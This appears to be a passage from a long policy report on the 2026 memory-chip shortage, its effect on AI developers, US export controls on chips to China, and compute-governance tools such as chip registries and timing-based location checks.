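That is an increase of 173%. It would be smaller if cloud companies resold memory they didn't need, but Evertiq reports that North American cloud companies ordered extra server memory after signing multi-year agreements. It attributes the rise in contract prices in the third quarter of 2026 mainly to these orders.

The average retail price of a 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit rose by 363% in the year to September 2026, according to *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026). Much of that increase reflects the general shortage, since the average price of all DRAM roughly quadrupled over a similar period. Nobody outside the companies can precisely measure the gap between what large and small buyers pay, because contract prices are confidential.

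### When reserved supply harms competition

A long-term agreement reserves part of a maker's output for a customer, while an exclusive one also bars the maker from selling to that customer's rivals. No memory maker is publicly known to have accepted an exclusive agreement, but many non-exclusive ones can together leave so little supply that the effect on a newcomer is similar.

US courts judge exclusive contracts by their effects, including how much of the market they close to rivals and for how long. In *Tampa Electric* (1961), the Supreme Court upheld a 20-year coal contract that covered less than 1% of the relevant market. EU courts also consider the combined effect of many similar contracts, as they did in a 1991 case about beer supplied to German bars. Together, memory agreements cover around half the market, but several competing buyers share that supply, so any one agreement would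 be difficult to challenge.

The best defence of these agreements is that they help makers build factories. Suppose a factory costs $20 billion and will earn $30 billion if demand stays strong but $8 billion if demand collapses. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the maker expects to earn $19 billion and will not build. A contract with a price floor and ceiling might change those earnings to $28 billion and $14 billion. The maker then expects $21 billion, so it builds the factory, and other buyers eventually benefit from the extra supply.

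This defence is stronger for the later years of a contract. A five-year agreement signed in July 2026 runs until 2031, but most large new factories will not start production before 2028. Until then, the contract mainly determines who gets the output of existing factories. Samsung had restarted construction at Pyeongtaek months before Wang reported its five-year deals, so contracts are not the only reason makers are building.

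Makers also don't need much help with cash at their current profit margins. They need confidence that demand will last, and a commitment to buy a minimum amount provides that without a large advance payment. If makers accepted smaller deposits, or kept some output from their new factories for later buyers, they could preserve much of the incentive to build while excluding fewer of their customers' competitors.

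A reservation is most worrying if the customer doesn't need the memory and is buying it to keep it from rivals. This strategy is expensive, because memory loses value as better products arrive, and the customer's other competitors benefit from a rival's shortage without paying for it. It makes more sense for a company with one close rival than for one with many. Regulators could look for this behaviour by comparing a customer's orders with its data centre plans and checking whether the customer can resell what it doesn't use.

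### What memory prices do to a hardware budget

TrendForce expects the largest cloud companies' capital spending to rise by 98% in 2026 and by a further 50% in 2027. Combined with its estimates of memory's share, 47% and then 68%, this gives the following amounts, with 2025 spending set at 100:

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 93 | 202 |
| Everything else | 105 | 95 |
| Total | 198 | 297 |

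Memory would absorb more than the whole increase in spending in 2027, so spending on everything else would fall by 9%. This is surprising because cloud companies are trying to install more accelerators. Memory may crowd out other equipment, or the 68% estimate may be too high. TrendForce also expects the average price of HBM to rise by 121% in 2027, partly because customers will buy more of the expensive HBM4.

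At a 47% share, halving memory prices would cut the cost of a given set of hardware by 23.5%. The same budget would then buy

1/(1 − 0.235) ≈ 1.31

times as much, or 31% more. At a 68% share it would buy about 52% more.

The industry could use that saving to install 31% more systems only if makers produced 31% more memory, assuming each system needs as much as before. If supply grew by only 20%, buyers with fixed budgets would bid for the available memory until its price was about 35% lower, instead of 50%, and they could install 20% more hardware. If supply did not grow, a lower price would save buyers money but give them no more computing as a group. A legal victory over the memory makers would therefore do little for AI developers' capacity until new factories opened.

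### How different developers are placed

Leading laboratories usually get most of their memory already installed in accelerators and servers, many of which belong to cloud companies. Google has its own accelerators and data centres, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on other companies' equipment.

| Developer | Usual source of hardware | Main difficulty in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Its own chips and data centres | Committing money years ahead |
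| OpenAI and Anthropic | Large multi-year deals | Demand beyond what they reserved |
| Smaller developers | Rented accelerators | Dependence on cloud companies |
| Universities | Grants and shared clusters | Budgets set before prices rose |
| Chinese developers | Domestic chips, limited imports and rented computing | Restricted access to advanced hardware |

Anthropic risks reserving both too little computing capacity and too much. The company disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments in a securities filing, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). That is more than 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Yet it blamed its operating loss that quarter mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. If sales grow faster than planned, Anthropic has to buy capacity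 at short notice, and if they stop growing, it will struggle to pay for what it has reserved.

Smaller developers usually rent computing power from cloud companies. This may become more common because cloud companies can buy memory at capped prices, while small companies pay the market price. Burke and colleagues report that Amazon expects more customers than ever to consider its cloud services as hardware becomes more expensive. Renting spares a small developer a large purchase, but the developer may have to rent from a company that sells competing models. Cloud companies are also short of capacity. Microsoft said in late October that demand for its AI infrastructure exceeded supply, according to TechRadar.

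Universities often fix a hardware budget long before they spend it. Suppose a research group received $200,000 for eight servers at $25,000 each, with $4,200 of each server's price going to 512 gigabytes of memory. Burke and colleagues found 512 gigabytes on sale for $23,811. At that price each server costs $44,611, and the grant buys only four, though a university with a supplier contract might pay less. Academic groups were already far from able to train a frontier model, so for them expensive memory mostly means fewer experiments and less independent testing of models that companies have released.

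Export controls also limit the accelerators and memory that Chinese developers can buy. These developers have some protection from the global contest for supply, because CXMT is expanding and Chinese companies design their own accelerators. Their models remain close behind the leading American ones. Burch puts the gap between the best models and open-weight ones (those anyone can download) at about three months in 2025, and many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Such a short lag suggests that a model's capability doesn't depend only on access to the best hardware.

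### Whether hardware decides who reaches the frontier

Capital, the most obvious rival explanation for who can build frontier models, is still necessary but no longer secures hardware quickly. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by early 2025, before the memory shortage, it had built a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs and released a model close to the best available. A newcomer with the same budget today would have to rent capacity, buy a company that already had it, or outbid existing customers for the remaining supply.

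Frontier developers need skilled researchers as well as hardware. Meta owned one of the world's largest collections of accelerators when it released Llama 4 in April 2025, but the model disappointed many developers. Meta then offered some researchers pay packages reportedly worth more than $100 million, which suggests it did not think more chips alone would solve the problem. Talent and hardware also reinforce each other, since researchers want to work where they can run large experiments.

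Electricity can be just as limiting as memory. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked data centre space with power. The following March, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said of the main bottleneck, "Right now, it's memory. It's been power in the past," according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Lightcap Sees Memory Shortage as Bottleneck Risk for AI* (2026). A company with power for 100,000 accelerators but memory for 80,000 gains nothing from more electricity. Once it finds more memory, power may become the limit. Reserving memory therefore helps only a developer that also has enough powered data centre space to use it.

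Cheaper training methods are the strongest reason to doubt that hardware alone determines who can build frontier models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on about 2,000 Nvidia accelerators and put the cost of the final run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. Although efficient methods helped DeepSeek get more from its hardware, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that year that the ban on advanced chips held the company back more than a lack of money did.

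The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If everyone improved at that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing would be about 27 months behind:

log₂(10) × 8 ≈ 27 months

A three-month lag would correspond to having about 23% less computing power than the leader. The hardware gap between the best-supplied American laboratories and most open-weight developers is probably much larger. Smaller developers must be catching up in other ways, such as using published research or training on a stronger model's outputs. Benchmarks may also understate the lag in capability, and leading laboratories have better, unreleased models. If methods now improve faster than Epoch AI estimated, a three-month lag would reflect a larger difference in computing power.

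Hardware therefore seems to matter more for staying at the frontier than for getting near it. Leaders can use the same efficient methods as everyone else and run more experiments with them. Developers also need accelerators to serve customers after training ends, so a small developer that matched a leading model could still lack the hardware to sell it widely. It would then miss the revenue that larger competitors use to reserve their next supply of chips.

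## Export controls and competition in memory and AI chips

Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, HBM and the machines that make them. Some researchers see such controls as a tool for AI safety, but the controls also change how much competition Nvidia and the memory makers face. Government policy also affected competition among DRAM makers in 1986, when the United States and Japan agreed on minimum chip prices.

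### The 1986 agreement with Japan

In the early 1980s Japanese companies overtook American ones in DRAM, and most American producers left the market during the slump of 1985. Micron, then a small Idaho company, accused four Japanese makers of dumping, or selling in the United States at unfairly low prices. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996) reports that the US Commerce Department then opened its own case on newer DRAM chips and provisionally found that Japanese companies were underpricing them by 20% to 109%. Japan signed the agreement in September 1986 to avoid duties on that scale.

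US officials then set a minimum price for each Japanese company every quarter, based on that company's cost data. The first minimum prices relied on old data, and the US price of a 256-kilobit chip almost doubled within weeks. Chips stayed cheaper elsewhere, so traders reportedly bought them in Asia and smuggled them across the Canadian and Mexican borders. A car boot held about 25,000 chips, enough to save a buyer more than $40,000 a trip.

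Japan's trade ministry, MITI, could raise export prices only by limiting supply. It gave companies production targets, and those that ignored them risked delays to their export licences. In February 1987 it recommended a 10% cut in output. Companies followed its guidance more closely after President Reagan put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods that April.

The price of the 256-kilobit chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, though DRAM chips usually get cheaper at that age. Irwin attributes the rise mainly to a boom in computer sales, and partly to MITI's cuts, which had also begun to reduce investment in factories.

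The agreement also set price floors for EPROMs, another type of memory chip, but their price did not jump. American companies had never left that market, and Japanese makers had a much smaller share of it. The agreement seems to have raised prices most where buyers had few other suppliers.

The economist Kenneth Flamm argued in his 1996 book *Mismanaged Trade* that the agreement unintentionally created a Japanese cartel, first guided by MITI and later run by the companies alone. *Flawed Policy*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, finds this convincing. Flamm's evidence includes press reports, interviews, and wide price gaps between North America, Europe and Asia. Irwin adds that US prices stayed well above the official floors from 1989, even as MITI intervened less. A private cartel could explain those prices, but so could companies that had merely learned to restrain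 themselves.

The agreement did little for most American chipmakers. According to *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (Baldwin, 1994), Japanese firms made about 90% of memory chips and earned unusually high profits. The agreement's price floors did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers could buy memory for less than their foreign rivals. Irwin cites an estimate that American chipmakers gained $260 million and foreign chipmakers gained $835 million, while American buyers lost $1.2 billion. Computer makers organised against the floors, and the two governments dropped them in 1991.

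High prices also sped up the entry of South Korean companies that the agreement did not cover, including Samsung and Hyundai (now SK hynix). Micron's sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988. All three of today's largest DRAM makers therefore benefited from an agreement meant to help American industry.

### How a trade limit can raise prices without an agreement

*Trade Restrictions as Facilitating Practices* (Krishna, 1985), a working paper published in a journal in 1989, shows how a limit on trade can reduce competition even if it doesn't reduce trade. In its model, a home company and a foreign company sell similar products and compete on price. The government then limits the foreign company's sales to exactly what it already sells.

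In Krishna's example, production costs nothing and sales depend on both prices:

home sales = 10 − 1.5 × home price + foreign price

foreign sales = 10 − 1.5 × foreign price + home price

Without a limit, each company charges 5, sells 7.5 units and earns 37.5. The home company does not charge more because too many of its customers would switch to its rival. If the foreign company cannot sell more than 7.5 units, it cannot take those customers, so the home company can raise its price. Solving the equations gives these results:

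| | No limit | Foreign sales limited to 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Home price | 5.00 | 5.22 or 7.00 (5.55 on average) |
| Foreign price | 5.00 | 5.65 |
| Home profit | 37.5 | 40.8 |
| Foreign profit | 37.5 | 38.9 |
| Home sales | 7.5 | 7.45 on average |

The home company has to vary its price unpredictably, charging 7.00 about a fifth of the time. If it always charged 7.00, the foreign company would raise its own price so far that the home company would earn more by undercutting it. Both companies earn more without communicating, at buyers' expense. A tariff would do less harm, because a foreign company that pays one can still expand when its rival raises prices.

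Irwin applies this argument to the 1986 agreement. It applies less neatly to memory makers today, because they compete largely on how much capacity they build. In the earlier three-firm example, where firms choose output, limiting one firm to the 22.5 units it already makes has no immediate effect. But limiting all three to that amount makes collusion easier to sustain, because a firm that cheats can't expand as much. Controls that stop a competitor from expanding can therefore help the others keep prices high, even if the controls don't reduce its current output.

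### What the modern controls cover

The American chip industry pushed for action against Japan in the 1980s, but Bown (2020) points out that it was a reluctant participant in the trade conflict with China that began in 2018. Branstetter (2024) explains in *Export Controls and US-China Technology Competition in an Interdependent World* that the Biden administration designed the export controls that followed to hold back China's technological capabilities, whereas earlier sanctions were usually meant to change a government's behaviour.

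| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US requires licences to sell China the most powerful accelerators and equipment for advanced logic, DRAM and flash |
| December 2022 | The US restricts sales of American technology to YMTC, China's largest flash maker |
| May 2023 | China bars operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products |
| October 2023 | The US extends the accelerator controls to chips that Nvidia had redesigned to comply with them |
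| December 2024 | The US restricts sales of HBM to China |
| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell its H200 accelerator to approved Chinese customers |
| November 2026 | The US announces controls on chips for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies |

The HBM rule uses a measure called memory bandwidth density, which is the data a stack can move per second divided by its area. A stack of HBM3, the generation that Nvidia used in its H100 accelerator, moves 819 gigabytes a second and covers roughly 110 square millimetres:

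819 / 110 ≈ 7.4 gigabytes per second per square millimetre

The rule covers memory that scores above 2, which included every type of HBM in production at the time. A conventional DDR5 chip scores below 0.1, so the rule doesn't cover ordinary memory. The rule also applies to HBM made in South Korea, because Samsung and SK hynix use American technology to make it.

Both companies also have large factories in China, which need imported equipment. The United States exempted them from the 2022 equipment controls, first for a year and then indefinitely. It withdrew the indefinite exemption in August 2025, and that December it granted licences covering only 2026. SK hynix's factory in Wuxi makes roughly a tenth of the world's DRAM. Losing that much output would raise prices by about 70%, at the short-run elasticity of −0.2 used earlier. American buyers would pay much of the increase, which gives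 the US government a strong reason to keep renewing the licences.

China's ban on Micron could have helped Samsung and SK hynix, since Chinese customers needed another supplier. In April 2023 the Financial Times reported that the White House had asked South Korea to discourage its companies from filling the gap. A private agreement among the three memory makers not to take one another's customers would be a cartel.

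Nvidia's sales to China changed again in late 2026. The H200 arrangement sent chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed staff to approve sales faster. But deliveries were still negligible in July, Li (2026) reports in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, and both Washington and Beijing were scrutinising the sales.

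On 17 November, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling the H200 in China. Nvidia still had US approval for the sales, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Jensen Huang, who had resigned days earlier, returned as chief executive on 23 November.

The Commerce Department issued its rule on overseas data centres the day before Kress's announcement. The rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to centres that provide significant computing power to companies in restricted countries, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). It also adds licence requirements for five more countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The rule takes effect after 90 days, in mid-February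 2027.

### Protection from Chinese competitors

Flash memory is the clearest example of export controls protecting established companies. In 2022 Apple was preparing to use YMTC's chips in iPhones sold in China. Nikkei reported that Apple dropped the plan that October, after the first US controls and under political pressure at home. Samsung, SK hynix, Micron and Japan's Kioxia therefore didn't have to compete with YMTC for orders from one of the world's largest memory buyers.

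The evidence is more mixed for DRAM. Controls stop CXMT from buying EUV machines and make other advanced equipment harder to get. Its chips therefore hold less data per square millimetre than its rivals' newest ones, which raises its costs. The controls may have slowed CXMT's expansion, but it still gained market share on its three larger rivals in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

Nobody knows how large CXMT would be without the export controls. If it were twice its present size, world DRAM supply would be about 9% higher, which would lower prices by about 16% over several years, assuming a demand elasticity of −0.5. This is probably near the upper end of the controls' effect on prices, because money and expertise also limit how fast a new company can grow.

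CXMT's results suggest it is not competing hard on price. 박 reports that its gross margin was 89.5% in the third quarter of 2026, slightly above Micron's 87% in its latest quarter. A newcomer trying to win customers with low prices would normally have a lower margin than an established rival, especially if its costs were higher. But CXMT has little reason to discount while it can sell everything it makes, so its effect on competition will be easier to judge when memory is plentiful again.

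### CXMT and the difficulty of making HBM

The controls also protect Chinese suppliers from foreign competition at home. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's advanced accelerator market had fallen from 95% to zero. Chinese AI developers that once preferred Nvidia now have to consider chips from Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, which need Chinese HBM.

Wang (2026), in *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage*, reports that CXMT's profits give it more resources to expand into high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The company had revenue of 118.7 billion yuan, or roughly $17 billion, in the third quarter of 2026. At a margin of 89.5%, its gross profit was about $15 billion, close to the cost of a leading-edge DRAM factory.

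Analysts put CXMT's 2025 capacity at 200,000 to 300,000 wafers a month, and its revenue suggests a similar figure for 2026. If each wafer produces 12,000 gigabits and CXMT sells them at the industry's average price of $1.90 per gigabit, it processes about 250,000 wafers a month, or around 12% of world capacity. The estimate would be lower if CXMT charged more than the average.

HBM has been much harder for CXMT. By late October 2026, the company reportedly planned to start making HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, even though its yield was only 20% to 30% (Hess, 2026, *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*). Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* says mass production could follow in 2027. Risk production means making early batches before the process is fully proven.

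One faulty layer can ruin a stack, so small improvements in yield matter a lot. Suppose CXMT uses 10,000 wafers a month for HBM, each with 500 dies, and builds the dies into stacks of eight. Each Huawei Ascend 910C accelerator needs eight stacks.

| Chance that each layer works | Yield of finished stacks | Accelerators supplied per year |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 25% | 232,000 |
| 90% | 43% | 404,000 |
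| 95% | 66% | 622,000 |

In this example, raising the success rate of each layer from 84% to 95% nearly triples the number of accelerators. Those 10,000 wafers are only about 4% of CXMT's capacity, so its main difficulties are learning to make HBM reliably and getting the equipment to stack and test it.

The memory shortage gives CXMT the money to make HBM but also discourages it from doing so. At a 25% yield, a wafer in the example produces about 3,000 gigabits of HBM, compared with 12,000 gigabits of conventional DRAM. The HBM would have to sell for $7.60 a gigabit to bring in as much revenue, nearly twice the $4 that Counterpoint expected for HBM4. CXMT may still make HBM because Chinese customers cannot legally buy foreign HBM, or because the Chinese government wants a domestic supply.

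In September 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis identified HBM as the main limit on Huawei's accelerator output. It estimated that Chinese companies had access to about 13 million stacks, mostly imported before the ban, which is enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. It expected CXMT to add about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for another 250,000.

That forecast now looks too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume by late November 2026. Huawei is shipping accelerators with own-brand HBM but has not said who makes it. If the HBM comes from old stock, Huawei's output could fall when that stock runs out. If a Chinese factory is making it, the controls are already less effective than CXMT's low yields suggest.

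### Where the withheld supply goes

Chips that companies cannot sell to China may become available to buyers elsewhere. The December 2024 HBM rule affected Samsung most. A source told Reuters that Chinese customers had provided about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year. SK hynix had less to lose because it sold most of its HBM to Nvidia. Samsung's Chinese customers mainly bought older HBM that Nvidia could not use in its newest accelerators, so at first the rule did little to help other buyers.

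The H200 would affect accelerator buyers more than memory buyers. At the end of 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026. Each contains 141 gigabytes of HBM, so 2 million would need about 2.3 billion gigabits. At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, the world produces around 400 billion gigabits of DRAM a year. Even if HBM takes three times as much wafer area per bit as other DRAM, these orders would use less than 2% of the world's DRAM wafers. Because Nvidia delivered so few H200s, its decision to stop selling them released very little supply.

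CXMT's growth probably helps foreign memory buyers, even those that don't buy its chips. When a Chinese phone or server maker buys from CXMT, it leaves more of Samsung's, SK hynix's and Micron's output for everyone else. If tighter equipment controls reduced CXMT's output, its customers would again compete for memory from the other three, and prices would rise outside China too.

### Smuggling and rented computing

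Export controls are less effective if restricted chips still reach China. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as quoted in The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he had not previously acknowledged the smuggling of Nvidia's advanced AI chips to China. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) reports that senators from both parties pressed him on what he knew.

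Huang blamed a complicated supply chain, in which a server can change hands several times after Nvidia sells the chips inside it. US investigators suspect Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer based in Singapore, of diverting chips to China. Huang testified that Nvidia became suspicious when Megaspeed would not let Nvidia staff inspect some servers still in their boxes. Nvidia later stopped shipments to Megaspeed. Both companies deny wrongdoing.

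In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. He also said "no company alone can stop smuggling". Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang defended Nvidia's compliance and said the company was strengthening its safeguards.

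Huang's testimony confirms that smuggling happens but doesn't establish its scale. The Center for a New American Security, a research group in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. For comparison, Kessler told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025. If both figures are about right, smuggling was a major source of chips for Chinese developers, particularly since Nvidia's chips are usually more powerful than Huawei's.

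Chinese developers can also rent computing power abroad. Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports that they were using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Renting did not necessarily break the rules, which mostly covered where chips went rather than who used them. The November rule is meant to close that gap.

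Chinese companies that rent chips abroad add to the competition for supply outside China. Renting 10,000 accelerators in Malaysia takes up as much of Nvidia's output as buying 10,000 for a data centre in Shanghai. If the new rule works, some of that rented capacity should become available to other customers in 2027.

### Whether controls slow China or pay for its independence

Supporters of the controls argue that they delay Chinese developers by limiting their computing power. HBM is the best evidence. Nearly two years after the ban, no Chinese company was making it in volume, while Samsung, SK hynix and Micron had moved on to HBM4. The smuggling and renting of foreign chips also suggest that the controls hurt Chinese companies, which would not take the risk or pay the extra cost if domestic chips were just as good.

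The evidence from AI models is weaker, since the best Chinese models have stayed close behind the leading American ones. But Chinese developers had stockpiled and smuggled chips, and without the controls their models might have been level or ahead. A better test would compare the performance of models trained entirely on Chinese accelerators with that of American models trained on similar budgets.

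Critics answer that the controls give Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have had to win from foreign companies. Huang has long made a version of this argument, though his company, Nvidia, stood to gain from selling chips in China. Technopolis News reports that in April 2026 he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". Japanese makers in the 1980s put some of their windfall into research and new equipment, and CXMT can do the same.

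But most of CXMT's windfall comes from the worldwide memory shortage, and the company would have earned much of it without any controls. China was also pursuing independence in chips well before 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and CXMT began in 2016. The controls help Chinese companies mainly by guaranteeing demand for products that are still worse than foreign ones, such as Huawei's accelerators and CXMT's HBM. The companies learn by making these products, as DRAM makers always have.

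Both sides could be right, because the controls appear to limit Chinese accelerator production now but may help China build a complete supply chain by the 2030s. CXMT's HBM yield is the most useful early sign. If it stays near 25% through 2027, the controls are still giving American developers time. If it reaches 60% or more, China will have overcome what SemiAnalysis identified as the main limit on its accelerator production, and the controls will have helped create the market for CXMT's HBM.

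A Chinese breakthrough could also weaken the three companies that now control HBM. If CXMT took 10% of the world market and the others lost sales in proportion, the HHI for HBM would fall from about 3,913 to 3,270, below the minimum possible with three suppliers. American developers would gain little directly unless their government allowed them to buy Chinese HBM.

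## Safety measures that depend on a small number of chip suppliers

The United States designed its chip export controls to hold back China, but governments could use the same supply chain to enforce safety rules on any AI developer. Researchers call this compute governance, meaning oversight of AI development through the chips and data centres it needs. Sastry and colleagues published the foundational paper on the idea in February 2024, and lawmakers and chipmakers have since begun to adopt parts of the approach.

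### What makes computing power governable

People can copy a trained model, dataset or algorithm and send it across the world in minutes, but accelerators are physical objects that a few companies make. Sastry and colleagues argue that this gives computing power four useful properties.

Computing power is detectable because training a frontier model takes thousands of accelerators and a lot of electricity. At about 2 kilowatts each, including cooling, 100,000 accelerators draw 200 megawatts, roughly as much as 160,000 American homes. Computing power is also excludable because a supplier can refuse to deliver chips. Its supply chain is concentrated, so a government can reach most of the market through a handful of companies.

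Computing power is also quantifiable. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 accelerators for 90 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and keeps them 40% busy. The training run uses

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

A regulator who knows the number of chips and the length of the run can therefore estimate its size without seeing the model.

Sastry and colleagues group the possible uses under visibility (knowing who is building what), allocation (steering chips towards beneficial projects) and enforcement (stopping dangerous ones). They present these as options and disagree about which are desirable.

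Governments have made the most progress on visibility. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission. A US reporting rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations lasted from October 2023 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The largest change in enforcement has been in tracking chips after export. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) described it as impossible to know an exported chip's location or owner. By late 2026, Nvidia had a tool that could check the identity and location, but not the owner, of a small share of its chips.

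### A registry from factory to data centre

A chip registry would record each advanced accelerator's serial number, owner and location. The packaging plant, where the logic die and HBM become one countable product, would make the first entry. Nvidia, the server maker, the distributor and the reseller would each report when they passed the chip on, and the data centre would report when it installed the chip. The registry would also record later sales, failures and scrapping.

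The registry relies on packaging as its chokepoint because TSMC packages most accelerators. It also needs cooperation from everyone further along the supply chain, which is harder to get. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a sales network with a few large distributors, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, but many small resellers around the world. Covering resales between foreign countries would require help from governments that may not want to give it.

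No government runs such a registry yet. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, has shipment records, but these show what a customer has received rather than what it still has.

A registry is only as good as the checks on it. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. An owner whose chips were secretly in China would struggle to bring them back in time. Suppose a company has diverted 1,000 of its 10,000 chips. The chance that a random request for 30 chips misses all the diverted ones is

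0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%

If the company had diverted only 100 chips, the same request would miss them 74% of the time, and BIS would have to ask for about 300 chips to have a 95% chance of catching the company. Honest owners could probably cope with small requests. A study of 1,056 Nvidia accelerators, cited by Avellar and Grunewald, found that their data centre already replaced about 0.45% of them each year because of faults.

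Inspectors could instead visit the data centre, but visits can be staged. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the conspirators showed inspectors non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial numbers after the real ones had gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works. Video inspections cost less, but AI-generated video could fool inspectors unless they give staff unpredictable instructions, such as to hold up a code.

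### How a location check works

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Grunewald works, identified timing as the most promising way to check where a chip is. A check has four steps:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key that nobody else has.
2. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number.
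3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
4. The server verifies the signature and measures how long the reply took.

A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and it has to go there and back. So if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most

10 × 200 / 2 = 1,000 km

from the server. Suppose the server is in Singapore. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km away.

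| Round trip | Farthest the chip can be | What the server's operator learns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | The chip is in or near Singapore |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | The chip is not in China, but could be in any of several countries |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | The chip could be in southern China, or in Singapore on a slow connection |

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains that a cheat can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster than physics allows. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is near the server, but a slow one proves very little because it may have been delayed on purpose. Putting another computer near the server to answer for the chip doesn't help, because that computer lacks the secret key and would have to forward the question to the real chip, which takes time.

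The 1,000 km limit assumes ordinary fibre. Radio links and some newer hollow fibres carry signals at close to 300 km per millisecond, which raises the limit to 1,500 km. The higher limit would still rule out Hainan in the example.

Using several servers can narrow the location further, since the chip must be within range of all of them. In the same study, measurements from 167 public landmarks placed an older Nvidia chip within 270 km of its declared site and a newer one within 44 km, and ruled out all 11 false locations that the researchers tried. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* puts the typical accuracy at about 60 miles (97 km) and argues that this is nearly always enough to identify the country. It is not enough near some borders, such as in northern Vietnam, where a data centre could be less than 97 km from China.

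More precise estimates are also easier to fool. Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route, so a regulator might assume that signals cover only 100 km per millisecond and conclude from a 20-millisecond reply that a chip is 1,000 km away. A smuggler with a direct private fibre line could produce the same reply time from 2,000 km away. Avellar and Grunewald warn about such lines and about hackers taking over the landmark servers. Regulators can avoid being misled by private lines if they rely on the physical limit on signal speed and place servers closer to the chips.

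A successful check shows that the holder of a particular key responded from within a certain distance at a certain time. It doesn't show who was using the chip or for what purpose, so a chip rented remotely by a Chinese company would pass. Chips in transit or in a warehouse can't respond. If someone extracts the key from a chip, another machine can respond in its place. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) therefore proposes stronger physical protection for keys.

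Location checks rely on accelerator design being concentrated in a few companies. Nvidia sells most accelerators, so an update to its firmware, the basic software built into a chip, could cover most of the market if data centre operators installed it and kept the chips connected. Fewer than 500 landmark servers could cover the world, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. The upper figure is about 15 minutes of Nvidia's revenue at its latest quarterly rate.

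Researchers disagree about how soon this could work. *Near-Term Verification Methods* lists it among measures that could be ready in about a year, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates two to four years. The longer estimate may be more accurate for customers who try to cheat, because security that deters an honest company might not stop a government with a well-equipped laboratory.

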